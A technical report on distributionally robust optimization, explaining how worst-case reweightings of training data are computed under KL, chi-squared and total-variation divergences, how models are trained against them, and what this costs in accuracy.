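# Worst-case distributions in robust training: how they are computed, how hard they are to fit, and what they cost in accuracy

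## What is a worst-case training distribution, and why train on one?

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a way of training statistical models for conditions that differ from those in the training data. Ordinary training minimizes a model's average error on the training data. DRO minimizes its average error on the worst-case training distribution, which is the reweighting of those data that gives the model the highest average error, within a limit the modeller sets. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) credit the idea to Herbert Scarf, who asked in 1958 how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand.

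In machine learning, the usual reason to train on a worst-case distribution is that the model will be used on data that differs from its training data. *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, a set of talk slides by Namkoong, gives the example of a classifier that predicts income from census records and is trained in California but applied in Puerto Rico. California is the source, the distribution that supplies the training data, and Puerto Rico is the target, the distribution on which the model is used. The two places have different official languages, and the relation between a person's record and their income differs most in occupations that require language. A model with no information about language cannot adjust for this. When Namkoong added language features to the Californian training data, performance in Puerto Rico improved.

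A model can also fail on part of its own source population without anyone noticing, because rare cases have little effect on average performance. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO), when it works, improves performance on those cases considerably while reducing average performance slightly. In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Duchi and Namkoong (2018) trained digit classifiers on 60,000 images, mostly handwritten digits with a small share of typed ones. Nothing in the data marked which images were typed. When typed digits made up 1.67 percent of the training set, the ordinary classifier misread fewer than 1 percent of handwritten test digits but 5.07 percent of typed ones, and 9.35 percent of typed nines. A robust classifier trained on the same images misread 3.82 percent of typed digits and 4.13 percent of typed nines. Its error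 rate on handwritten digits was at most 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points higher.

### Two objectives

Write the training data as $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is an input and $y_i$ its label. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters, and let the loss $\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$ be a number that grows as the prediction for example $i$ gets worse. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), and its robust counterpart then solve

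$$\text{ERM:}\quad \min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) \qquad\qquad \text{DRO:}\quad \min_{\theta}\ \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

ERM gives every example the same weight, $1/n$. DRO allows the weights $q_i$ to vary, as long as they are nonnegative and sum to one, and the weight vector is in a permitted set $\mathcal{Q}$.

In the robust formula, the inner max is over the permitted weights, and it gives the highest weighted loss a given model can have. This step is usually described as an adversary choosing the weights after seeing the model. The outer min then selects the model whose highest loss is lowest. Different models make different mistakes, so each has its own worst-case distribution, and it matters whether the term refers to the distribution for some fixed model or for the one that robust training produces. If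 $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the equal weights, there is nothing to maximize over and DRO is the same as ERM.

The two objectives can select different models even in a very small example. Suppose 90 percent of the data come from a majority group and 10 percent from a minority, and all examples within a group have the same loss. Model A has a loss of 0.1 on the majority and 1.0 on the minority, while model B has 0.2 and 0.4. On the original data, A averages 0.19 and B averages 0.22, so ERM selects A. Now suppose the adversary can raise the minority's share to as much as 30 percent. The worst-case loss is then 0.37 for A and 0.26 for B, so DRO selects B, even though its average loss on the original data is 0.03 higher.

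### The ambiguity set

The ambiguity set $\mathcal{Q}$ contains the distributions the adversary may choose from. It usually includes every distribution whose divergence from the training data is at most $\rho$, called the radius.

An f-divergence measures that distance one example at a time. Let $t_i = n q_i$ be the factor by which example $i$'s weight has changed, so that $t_i = 3$ means a tripled weight and $t_i = 0$ means a deleted example. Choose a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$, apply it to each factor, and average:

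$$D_f(q \,\|\, p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(n q_i), \qquad \mathcal{Q} = \{\, q : D_f(q \,\|\, p) \le \rho \,\}$$

Here $p$ denotes the equal weights. Examples whose weights don't change add nothing to the total, and the radius is the most the total can be. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, chi-squared divergence and total variation differ only in the function $f$. The table gives the forms in Kuhn and colleagues' survey, and the last column applies each to the example above, in which a minority's share rises from 10 to 30 percent.

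| Divergence | $f(t)$ | Radius needed to raise a 10% minority to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| KL | $t \log t - t + 1$ | 0.15 |
| Chi-squared | $(t-1)^2$ | 0.44 |
| Total variation | $\tfrac{1}{2}\lvert t-1 \rvert$ | 0.20 |

To interpret a radius, one therefore needs to know which divergence it refers to and how the paper scales that divergence. Duchi and Namkoong multiply chi-squared by one half, which turns the 0.44 into 0.22. *DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a Python library for these methods, omits the factor of one half from total variation, which turns the 0.20 into 0.40. Copying a radius from one paper into another's code may double or halve the divergence the adversary is allowed.

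The functions also grow at different speeds. Chi-squared penalizes very large factors heavily, KL penalizes them less, and total variation adds the same penalty for each extra unit of weight, however much an example already has. These differences determine which examples the adversary gives more weight and by how much. The next section derives explicit formulas for the weights. The robust digit classifier used chi-squared with a radius of 50, which in Duchi and Namkoong's scaling is enough to put all of the weight on about one percent of the training images.

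### Reweighting creates no new examples

An adversary of this kind can only change the weights of observed examples, however large the radius. Under KL and chi-squared, this follows from the definition because any distribution that gives weight to something absent from the data is at infinite distance, as Kuhn and colleagues explain. Total variation stays finite for such distributions, so an unrestricted total-variation set would let the adversary put some weight on any input. Most work on the subject explicitly restricts the set to distributions over the observed examples, and this report uses "total variation" in that restricted sense from here on. Wasserstein sets, the main alternative, instead let the adversary move the examples, with a limit on how far they travel.

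The digit experiment shows that DRO, which can only amplify a minority already in the data, is a poor substitute for collecting examples of a missing one. With no typed digits in the training data, ERM misread 17.35 percent of typed test digits and DRO misread 16.78 percent. On typed sixes DRO did worse, with an error of 38.39 percent against 35.63 percent for ERM. Replacing one training image in a thousand with a typed digit cut the ERM error on typed digits to 12.14 percent, a far larger reduction than switching to DRO had achieved, and DRO trained on the same data reached 10.4 percent. When typed digits made up 10 percent of the training data, the errors were 2.1 percent for ERM and 0.61 percent for DRO.

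### Two ways for a distribution to change

The distribution of examples factors as $P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$, where $P(x)$ is how often each input occurs and $P(y \mid x)$ is how likely each label is for a given input. An X-shift changes $P(x)$, and a Y|X-shift changes $P(y \mid x)$.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, study both shifts with a classifier that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. Training it only on people aged 25 or under and applying it to the general population produces an X-shift, because the training data contains no older people. Training it in West Virginia and applying it in Maryland produces a Y|X-shift. The West Virginia model doesn't use education, which affects employment, so people with the same model inputs have different chances of having a job in the two states. Rents are a simpler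 example of a Y|X-shift. The lecture slides *Week 2* (2025) list the average one-bedroom flat at $3,075 in Manhattan and $1,050 in Pittsburgh, so a model that uses the number of bedrooms but not the city cannot predict rents accurately in both.

Under a pure X-shift, a single model can in principle serve source and target equally well, because the correct answer for each input stays the same. Under a Y|X-shift the correct answers differ, so a model that cannot tell source from target has to get answers wrong in at least one of them. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) reports that X-shifts are prevalent in computer vision, where people label different images consistently, and Y|X-shifts in tables, where important variables are often missing. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, likewise found that Y|X-shifts were the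 most common kind in their tabular datasets.

An f-divergence set over whole examples allows shifts both in the inputs and in the relation between inputs and labels. If the adversary gives more weight to everyone over 60, the mix of inputs changes. If it gives more weight only to people over 60 whose labels the model got wrong, the apparent relation between age and label changes too. Duchi and Namkoong note that allowing both shifts makes their method more conservative than most methods for adapting a model to a known target, which typically allow only the inputs to shift. The adversary selects examples only by their loss, which can be high for quite different reasons.

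### Rare, too varied, or random

Some examples have high loss only because they are rare. This was true of the typed digits, which the classifier could recognize well once training gave them enough weight.

Other examples are hard because of the model. A training method can produce only certain functions, such as all linear functions of the inputs or all decision trees up to some depth. This set is the model class, and its capacity is the variety of patterns it can fit at once. Duchi and Namkoong built a regression problem in which the outcome follows one linear rule for 95 percent of cases and a second rule, with a steeper slope on one input, for the 5 percent in which that input is largest. A linear model can fit either rule but not both, so robust training produces a slope in between, with some error on both groups. In their simulation, losses in the hardest tenth of cases fell as the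 radius grew, while average loss rose slightly. A model class that allowed the slope to change at the right value of that input could fit both rules, because the input determines which rule applies.

Label noise is different because no model can predict it from the inputs. In another of their simulations, a straight boundary determines the correct label, and a random tenth of the labels are then flipped. Nothing in the inputs indicates which labels were flipped, so the best achievable accuracy on fresh data is 90 percent, whatever the model's capacity. Such noise is called irreducible, but whether it is depends on which inputs are available. Labels that seem random in a table without an education column may become predictable once someone adds that column.

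The adversary uses only each example's loss, so it does not distinguish between a typed nine, a case from the steep 5 percent and a flipped label.

### What the guarantee covers

Robust training comes with a promise. Call the trained model $\hat\theta$. Then for every distribution $Q$ in the ambiguity set,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(\hat\theta; x, y)\big] \;\le\; \max_{Q' \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_{Q'}\big[\ell(\hat\theta; x, y)\big]$$

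and no other model in the class has a smaller right-hand side. The inequality holds by construction, since an average over one member of the set cannot exceed the highest average over all of them. Its value is that the modeller need not know in advance which $Q$ will turn up. Model B in the earlier example has a loss of at most 0.26 whatever the minority's share, up to 30 percent.

Strictly, this is a statement about reweightings of the training sample. Extending it to the population from which the sample was drawn requires enough data, and a more permissive divergence requires more. For bounded losses, Duchi and Namkoong prove that the gap between the robust model's worst-case loss on the population and the best attainable shrinks at a rate of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ under chi-squared, so halving the gap takes roughly four times the data. For a more permissive divergence, whose $f$ grows like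 $t^{1.5}$ instead of $t^2$, the rate is about $1/n^{1/3}$, and halving the gap takes eight times the data.

The guarantee covers only distributions inside the set. If the minority's share rises to 60 percent, which is outside the set, model B's loss is 0.32, above the bound of 0.26. The mathematics does not ensure that real shifts fall inside the set, and Namkoong describes the usual choice of set, in slides, as arbitrary and driven mainly by mathematical convenience. Duchi and Namkoong also state explicitly that the bound does not guarantee that DRO will beat ERM on a target that is inside the set but is not the worst case.

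The bound also applies to loss rather than accuracy. In the simulation with flipped labels, Duchi and Namkoong gradually rotated the boundary in the test data until every correct label had reversed. ERM had the lowest average loss when the boundary did not move, and the most robust model had the lowest under large rotations. But a model that has learned the original boundary will misclassify most cases once the labels reverse, so the robust model's lower loss there probably reflects less extreme scores rather than better predictions.

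Finally, the bound may be valid but too high to be useful. In the earlier example, a tenth of the labels were flipped at random. A total-variation radius of 0.20 lets the adversary raise their share to 30 percent, as it did for the minority group, and no model's expected accuracy on the resulting distribution can exceed 70 percent. At a radius of 0.40, half of the weight is on flipped labels, and the inputs no longer help predict the labels. Training on that distribution doesn't help with the typed nines, which were the reason for using it. In *Bitrate-Constrained DRO*, Setlur, Dennis and colleagues raise a similar concern about a closely related method, which trains on a fixed fraction of the data with the highest loss. The points it selects may be a contrived set that matches no meaningful group.

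The case for DRO depends on a model being able to learn something from the worst distribution in the set, but there may be no model that can fit that distribution.

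## How is the worst-case distribution computed under KL, chi-squared and total variation?

For a fixed model, each training example has a fixed loss, so the worst-case distribution is the set of $n$ weights that makes the weighted average loss as high as the radius allows. All three divergences have an explicit solution. Under KL, an example's weight grows exponentially with its loss. Under chi-squared, it grows linearly, and the examples with the lowest losses may get no weight. Under total variation, the solution moves weight from the examples with the lowest losses to those with the highest loss.

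### One equation for all three

Write $\ell_i$ for the fixed model's loss on example $i$. The adversary's problem is

$$\max_{q}\ \sum_{i=1}^n q_i \ell_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^n q_i = 1,\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n f(nq_i) \le \rho$$

The method of Lagrange multipliers replaces the last two constraints with prices. Let $\lambda \ge 0$ be the price of a unit of divergence and $\eta$ the price of a unit of weight. In terms of the factors $t_i = nq_i$, the adversary then maximizes

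$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\, t_i(\ell_i - \eta) - \lambda f(t_i) \,\Big] + \lambda\rho + \eta$$

Each example has its own term in this sum, so the adversary can choose each factor separately. Where $f$ has a derivative, setting the derivative of the term to zero gives

$$f'(t_i) = \frac{\ell_i - \eta}{\lambda}$$

If the solution would be negative, the factor is zero. Because $f$ is convex, $f'$ never decreases, so an example with a higher loss never gets a smaller factor than one with a lower loss. The last step is to find the two Lagrange multipliers at which the weights sum to one and the divergence equals $\rho$.

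Substituting the best factors back into the sum gives the dual problem, which has the same optimal value:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0,\ \eta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \lambda f^*\!\left(\frac{\ell_i-\eta}{\lambda}\right) + \lambda\rho + \eta, \qquad f^*(s) = \max_{t \ge 0}\,\{st - f(t)\}$$

Duchi and Namkoong build their method on this result, which they take from Alexander Shapiro. The dual has two unknowns, while the original problem has $n$. Any pair of values for these unknowns gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a search that stops early still returns a valid bound.

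### KL: exponential weights

For KL, $f'(t) = \log t$, so $t_i = \exp((\ell_i - \eta)/\lambda)$. Changing $\eta$ multiplies every factor by the same amount, and the requirement that the weights sum to one removes it:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i/\lambda)}{\sum_{j=1}^n \exp(\ell_j/\lambda)}$$

*Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026) calls this the Gibbs or exponential-tilting form. It is also the softmax function that classifiers use to turn scores into probabilities, with $\lambda$ as the temperature. An example's weight doubles each time its loss rises by $0.69\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is large, the weights are nearly equal, and as $\lambda$ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the example with the highest loss. Every example keeps some weight for any positive $\lambda$.

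In the dual, Kuhn and colleagues eliminate $\eta$ in the same way, which leaves a convex problem in one variable:

$$\min_{\lambda > 0}\ \lambda\rho + \lambda \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \exp(\ell_i/\lambda)\right)$$

Bisection works too, because the divergence of the weights falls as $\lambda$ rises. Each step computes the divergence at a trial $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ if the divergence is above $\rho$ and lowers it otherwise. Each radius $\rho$ has a unique multiplier $\lambda$, but a method that solves many inner problems has to search for it every time. *Robust Stochastic Outperformance under Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity* (2025) avoids the repeated search by fixing $\lambda$ and dropping the radius.

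Kuhn and colleagues also show that if the data are normally distributed and the loss is a linear function of them, tilting to the worst case shifts the mean of the distribution without changing its spread. The expected loss rises by $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations. Duchi and Namkoong note that the KL worst-case loss on a population is infinite unless the loss has a moment generating function, which roughly means that the probability of a large loss must fall at least exponentially. On a finite sample the worst-case loss is always finite, but it may keep growing as more data bring in more extreme losses.

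### Chi-squared: linear weights with a cutoff

With $f(t) = (t-1)^2$, the derivative is $2(t-1)$, and the factors are

$$t_i = \max\left\{0,\ 1 + \frac{\ell_i - \eta}{2\lambda}\right\}$$

Suppose first that no factor reaches zero. The factors have to average one, so $\eta$ must equal the mean loss $\bar\ell$. Their squared distances from one have to average $\rho$, which makes $1/(2\lambda)$ equal to $\sqrt{\rho/V}$, where $V$ is the variance of the losses. The result is

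$$q_i = \frac{1}{n}\left[1 + \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{V}}\,(\ell_i - \bar\ell)\right], \qquad \text{worst-case loss} = \bar\ell + \sqrt{\rho V}$$

Within this range, minimizing the worst-case loss is the same as minimizing the average loss plus a penalty on how much the losses vary.

The formula holds until the example with the lowest loss has no weight left, which happens at $\rho = V/(\bar\ell - \ell_{\min})^2$. Above that radius the adversary drops the easiest examples altogether. The rest get weights proportional to $\ell_i - c$, where $c$ is a cutoff that rises with the radius. The dual again has one variable:

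$$\min_{c}\ c + \sqrt{1+\rho}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max\{0,\ \ell_i - c\}^2}$$

*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) finds the cutoff $c$ by bisection. At the correct $c$, the average of the squared excesses over $c$ equals $1+\rho$ times the square of their average. Sorting the losses also works. For a fixed number of examples kept, that condition is a quadratic equation in $c$, and the correct number is the one whose solution lies between the largest loss dropped and the smallest loss kept.

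### Total variation: from the bottom to the top

The total-variation function $\tfrac12|t-1|$ has slope $-\tfrac12$ below one and $+\tfrac12$ above it. An example therefore keeps its original weight if its loss is within $\lambda/2$ of $\eta$, and gets no weight if its loss is further below $\eta$. If its loss were further above $\eta$, its weight would grow without limit, because each extra unit of weight adds the same penalty. The weights could not then sum to one, so $\eta + \lambda/2$ must equal the highest loss, and only the example with that loss gains weight.

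No search is needed. Sort the losses, remove a total weight of $\rho$ starting from the lowest, and add it to the highest. Kuhn and colleagues give the resulting value, which for a sample is

$$\rho\,\ell_{\max} + (1-\rho)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\rho}$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $1-\rho$ is the average loss over the worst $1-\rho$ share of the data, which is the share that remains after the deletion. If several examples tie for the lowest loss, any of them can lose weight, so the worst-case distribution may not be unique.

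Only the order of the losses affects these weights. If the highest loss doubles, the worst-case loss rises but every weight stays the same. The size of the dataset doesn't affect the added weight. With a radius of 0.2 and no ties at the top, a single image out of 60,000 would receive a fifth of all the weight. If that image has a wrong label, a fifth of the training signal is wrong, which is one reason some methods trim outliers first.

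### Ten losses under the three adversaries

A model with ten training examples might have a loss of 0.1 on six of them, 0.5 on two, 1.0 on one and 3.0 on one. The mean loss is then 0.56 and the variance 0.7424. The hardest example gets about the same weight under each divergence with $\lambda = 2$ for KL (a radius of 0.16), a radius of 0.5 for chi-squared and a radius of 0.2 for total variation.

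| Loss | Number of examples | Original weight of each | KL | Chi-squared | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.100 | 0.070 | 0.062 | 0.067 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.100 | 0.086 | 0.095 | 0.100 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.110 | 0.136 | 0.100 |
| 3.0 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.299 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| **Average loss** | | **0.56** | **1.13** | **1.17** | **1.14** |

Each weight in the KL column is $\exp(\ell_i/2)$ divided by the sum of those terms, 15.01. For the hardest example, that is $4.48/15.01 = 0.299$. For chi-squared, the slope is $\sqrt{0.5/0.7424} = 0.821$, so the hardest example's factor is $1 + 0.821 \times 2.44 = 3.00$, and the worst-case loss is $0.56 + \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.7424} = 1.17$. Total variation moves 0.2 of the weight from a loss of 0.1 to a loss of 3.0, which adds $0.2 \times 2.9 = 0.58$ to the mean. The table takes that weight evenly from the six easiest examples, but taking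 it all from two of them would give the same worst-case loss.

All three adversaries raise the weight of the hardest example, but they differ on the one with a loss of 1.0. Chi-squared raises its weight by 36 percent, KL raises it by 10 percent, and total variation leaves it unchanged. Chi-squared gives more weight to every example with a loss above the mean of 0.56, while KL does so only when $\exp(\ell_i/\lambda)$ is above its average, which here requires a loss of more than 0.81.

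The gap widens as the adversary gets stronger. The next table uses a chi-squared radius of 4, above the 3.51 at which the easiest examples reach zero weight. It uses a KL radius of 0.98 and a total-variation radius of 0.574, which give the hardest example the same weight as it has under chi-squared.

| Loss | KL | Chi-squared | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (each of six) | 0.028 | 0 | 0.004 |
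| 0.5 (each of two) | 0.043 | 0.068 | 0.100 |
| 1.0 | 0.074 | 0.189 | 0.100 |
| 3.0 | 0.674 | 0.674 | 0.674 |
| **Average loss** | **2.16** | **2.28** | **2.23** |

Chi-squared now nearly doubles the second-hardest example's original weight, while KL reduces it. KL also keeps about 17 percent of the total weight on the six easy examples, while chi-squared gives them none. So if losses vary within a hard group, chi-squared is more likely to raise the weight of the whole group, and KL is more likely to concentrate weight on the examples with the highest losses.

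The example also shows that fixing $\lambda$ differs from fixing the radius. Suppose the model changes and the highest loss rises from 3.0 to 6.0. With the KL radius held at 0.16, the hardest example's weight stays at about 0.30. With $\lambda$ held at 2, the weight rises to 0.66 and the divergence rises from 0.16 to 0.91. A training run with a fixed $\lambda$ therefore faces a stronger adversary when the losses are more spread out. Levy and colleagues still suggest tuning $\lambda$ directly on validation data, because the modeller seldom knows the right radius.

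### Radii are not comparable

At a common radius of 0.2, the ten losses have a worst-case average of 1.21 under KL, 1.14 under total variation and 0.95 under chi-squared. This ranking depends on the radius, because the three divergences grow at different rates. A radius can be interpreted as the smallest share of the data the adversary could keep if it deleted the rest and weighted the remaining data equally. Keeping a share $\alpha$ requires a radius of $\log(1/\alpha)$ under KL, $1/\alpha - 1$ under chi-squared and $1-\alpha$ under total variation.

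| Share of the data kept | KL | Chi-squared | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.69 | 1 | 0.50 |
| One tenth | 2.30 | 9 | 0.90 |
| One hundredth | 4.61 | 99 | 0.99 |

At a radius of 9, a chi-squared adversary can put all the weight on a tenth of the data, while a KL adversary can put it all on one example in 8,100, or about seven images out of 60,000.

Papers also scale the divergences differently, so the same radius can give different worst-case averages. Levy and colleagues halve chi-squared, as Duchi and Namkoong do, so a radius of 0.5 in their code gives the ten losses a worst-case average of 1.42 instead of 1.17. In the Python library by Liu and colleagues, a total-variation setting of 0.2 gives an average of 0.85 instead of 1.14.

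KL also depends on the order of its arguments. The formulas above use the divergence of the new weights from the original ones. Swapping the arguments gives what Kuhn and colleagues call the likelihood ambiguity set, which has a different worst case and, unless restricted, allows some weight on outcomes absent from the data.

#### Pinsker's inequality

Pinsker's inequality gives one exact relation between KL and total variation:

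$$\mathrm{TV}(q, p) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)}$$

Levy and colleagues use, for another purpose, a property of entropy that implies the inequality. KL is at least half the square of $\sum_i |q_i - p_i|$, and that sum is twice the total variation, so the inequality follows by rearranging.

Every distribution within a KL radius of $\rho$ is therefore also within a total-variation radius of $\sqrt{\rho/2}$, so the total-variation adversary with that radius is at least as strong as the KL adversary. In the example, a KL radius of 0.16 gives a total-variation bound of 0.28, while the KL worst case moves 0.21 of the weight. The corresponding bound on the loss is 1.38, compared with a true worst-case loss of 1.13 under KL.

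A bound on total variation does not bound KL divergence. Moving a fifth of the weight onto one example gives a total variation of 0.2 whatever the size of the dataset, but the KL divergence is 1.07 with a thousand examples and 2.44 with a million.

#### Small radii

When the reweighting is slight, a KL radius of $\rho$ gives nearly the same worst case as a chi-squared radius of $2\rho$, because the KL function is about half of $(t-1)^2$ near $t = 1$. The worst-case loss is then roughly $\bar\ell + \sqrt{2\rho V}$. At $\rho = 0.16$, this approximation gives 1.05 for the ten losses, while the true value is 1.13 because exponential weighting puts more weight on the one large loss.

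The agreement can fail even for a shrinking radius if extreme values are common enough. In *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization*, Van Parys and Zwart (2026) study cautious estimates of average revenue, where the risk is estimating too high. Earlier work had found that KL-based and variance-adjusted estimates become equivalent as the radius shrinks for data with a limited set of possible values. They show that this equivalence fails for heavy-tailed data, where the variance adjustment overcompensates for outliers and gives needlessly low estimates.

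These conversions don't determine which divergence or radius suits a given problem, and Duchi and Namkoong regard that choice as an open question. They suggest deliberately splitting the training data into validation sets that differ, for instance by label or size of loss, and choosing the settings that do well across them.

### Training the model and the weights together

Every change to the model changes its losses, which changes the worst-case weights, so training has to find the model and the weights together. The three main approaches differ mostly in how much data they can handle.

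#### Convex reformulation

The first approach replaces the inner maximization with its dual, which turns the min-max problem into an ordinary minimization over the model's parameters $\theta$ and the two dual variables, $\lambda$ and $\eta$. Duchi and Namkoong point out that if the loss is convex in $\theta$, as it is for linear and logistic regression, the objective is convex in $\theta$, $\lambda$ and $\eta$ together, so a standard solver can find the global optimum.

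For KL, each training example contributes one constraint of the form

$$\lambda \exp\!\left(\frac{\ell_i(\theta) - \eta}{\lambda}\right) \le u_i$$

and the solver keeps the average of the $u_i$ small. Constraints of this shape define an exponential cone, which several solvers handle directly. *Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications* (2020) derives this form and extends it to problems in which some decisions must be whole numbers. The drawback is speed, since general-purpose solvers slow down when there are many examples and many parameters.

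#### Alternating updates

The second approach alternates between updating the weights and updating the model. Each iteration computes the losses, finds the worst-case weights $q^*$ from the formulas above, and takes a step that lowers the weighted loss. The gradient of the worst-case loss is the weighted average of the examples' gradients, $\sum_i q^*_i \nabla \ell_i(\theta)$, so there is no need to differentiate the weights. For convex losses, a minimax theorem ensures that a saddle point in the model and weights exists for the process to approach.

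The steps have to be small because a model trained to completion against one set of weights can do badly on the examples that had little weight, and training on the next set may reverse the change. Another version avoids this by working in the dual. According to Levy and colleagues, Hashimoto and colleagues alternate between fitting the model with the multiplier fixed and searching for the multiplier with the model fixed. Both steps lower the same objective, so it cannot rise from one round to the next if each step succeeds.

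The divergence determines how smoothly the weights change as the losses change. Levy and colleagues show that when an objective penalizes chi-squared divergence with coefficient $\lambda$, the total change in the weights is at most the largest change in any example's loss divided by $\lambda$. The same bound holds for KL. Under total variation, a tiny change in the losses can give a different example the highest loss, and all the added weight then moves to that example. CVaR has a similar problem at its threshold, and Levy and colleagues smooth it by adding a KL term.

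#### Minibatches

Computing the exact weights requires the loss on every training example, which takes a lot of computation for large datasets. Ordinary training can use a small random batch at each step instead, because the batch's average loss is an unbiased estimate of the average over all the data. But a batch's worst-case loss is too low on average, because a small batch often misses the hardest examples.

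With one example per batch, there is nothing to reweight, so robust training is the same as ERM. The bias shrinks as batches grow. For the ten losses, under total variation with a radius of 0.2, the average worst-case loss is 0.56 for batches of one, 0.70 for batches of two and 0.86 for batches of five, compared with 1.14 for the full data.

Levy and colleagues accept this bias and control it through the batch size. At each step, their method draws a batch, computes the worst-case weights within it, and updates the model using the weighted gradient. They prove that the bias disappears as batches grow. For chi-squared with a fixed radius, it is at most of order $\sqrt{(1+\rho)\log n / n}$, where $n$ is now the batch size. For chi-squared with a fixed penalty coefficient $\lambda$, it falls faster, in proportion to $1/n$. The batch size needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the size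 of the dataset.

They tested the method on linear classifiers that used features from pretrained neural networks, using the mixed handwritten and typed digits and ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. With a chi-squared penalty and batches of 5,000, training on ImageNet came within 2 percent of the best objective value in 16.5 minutes, compared with 380 minutes when every step used all the data. On the digits, the times were 4.4 and 37 minutes. Batches of 50 also reached that level on both datasets, but batches of 10 never reached it on the digits.

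Levy and colleagues also built an estimator that removes most of the bias by occasionally drawing a much larger batch. It has the better theoretical guarantee, but its gradients were so noisy that plain minibatches worked better in practice. A fixed chi-squared radius remains the hardest case in theory. They handle it by minimizing the penalized objective over both the model and $\lambda$, one range of $\lambda$ at a time, but their upper bound on the number of steps is still above the known lower bound.

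The resulting models improved more on loss than on accuracy. On the digits, the worst subgroup's loss was 17.5 to 27 percent lower than under ERM, while its accuracy rose slightly and the average changed little. On ImageNet, accuracy in the ten worst classes rose by roughly 4 percentage points, and average accuracy fell by about 1 point. The proofs assume convex losses, so the same code runs on deep networks but isn't guaranteed to find the best robust model.

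### The dro library

Liu and colleagues' Python library, dro, implements 14 robust formulations, including ones based on all three divergences, for linear models, kernel methods, tree ensembles and neural networks. It passes the convex reformulation to a solver for linear and kernel models, and uses approximate training for trees and neural networks. The package page lists KL and chi-squared for tree ensembles and chi-squared for neural networks, but total variation only for linear models.

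Much of the work on the library went into speed. With thousands of training examples, adding the constraints for each one separately can take longer than solving the problem, so the library builds them all in one operation. Liu and colleagues report that, with 10,000 examples, this and related changes cut the running time from 32 seconds to 2.3 for KL and from 45 seconds to 0.9 for total variation.

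Once the user has fitted a linear model, the function `worst_distribution` holds the model fixed, computes its loss on each example and solves the inner maximization for the chosen divergence and radius. Liu and colleagues give the example of a logistic regression on 100 synthetic points with a chi-squared radius of 1, which is large enough to delete half of the points and double the weight of the rest. A second function, `evaluate`, estimates the model's loss on new data from the original distribution, correcting for the fact that the model was fitted to the training examples.

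`worst_distribution` returns the worst case for the robust model that the library has just fitted, not for an ERM model trained on the same data. According to the package page, the function is available only for linear models. The closed forms require just a list of losses, though, so for a neural network or a tree ensemble one can record the loss on each training example and compute the weights in a few lines of code.

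## Why does the adversary pick the distribution that is hardest to fit?

The formulas for the worst-case weights do not include how well another model could do on the reweighted data. Robust training still tends to end at a distribution that no model fits well, because training lowers the loss wherever it can between reweightings, and the adversary then moves the weight elsewhere. Over time the extra weight collects on examples whose loss training cannot reduce.

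For convex losses, a minimax theorem implies that the adversary's distribution at the robust optimum is the one in the ambiguity set that is hardest to fit. This is the distribution on which the lowest loss that any model in the class can reach is highest.

### Swapping the min and the max

Write $L(\theta, q) = \sum_i q_i\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$ for the weighted loss. In DRO, the modeller chooses a model and the adversary responds with weights. In the reverse order, the adversary commits to a distribution and the modeller then fits a model to it. The two orders are related by

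$$\max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}}\ \min_{\theta}\ L(\theta, q) \;\le\; \min_{\theta}\ \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}}\ L(\theta, q)$$

The left side takes the lowest achievable loss on each distribution and then the highest of these values, so it measures how hard the hardest distribution is to fit. Kuhn and colleagues call it the dual DRO problem. They find it somewhat unrealistic as a decision problem because it assumes the modeller sees the distribution before choosing a model.

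The inequality holds for any model class, including neural networks. If every model has a loss of at least 0.69 on some permitted distribution, no model can have a worst-case loss below 0.69. Similarly, Słowik, Bottou and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Relation between Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Curation* that DRO cannot do better on any subpopulation than the best model trained for that subpopulation alone.

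Equality takes more. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, proved that the two sides are equal under these conditions:

- The models form a convex set, and so do the distributions.
- At least one of the two sets is compact, which in finite dimensions means closed and bounded.
- The objective is convex in the model and concave in the distribution, and it meets a mild continuity requirement in each.

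Sion's theorem also covers weaker forms of convexity and concavity, but DRO with a convex loss doesn't need them. When the adversary reweights $n$ training examples, its side of the problem meets the theorem's conditions because the weighted loss is linear in the weights, and therefore concave. The set of weights is also closed and bounded, and it is convex because $f$ is convex. The only real restriction is that the model's parameters must come from a convex set and its loss must be convex in them. Linear and logistic regression meet both requirements. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) checks the same conditions for a set in which the adversary can also move the examples, where compactness must be proved separately.

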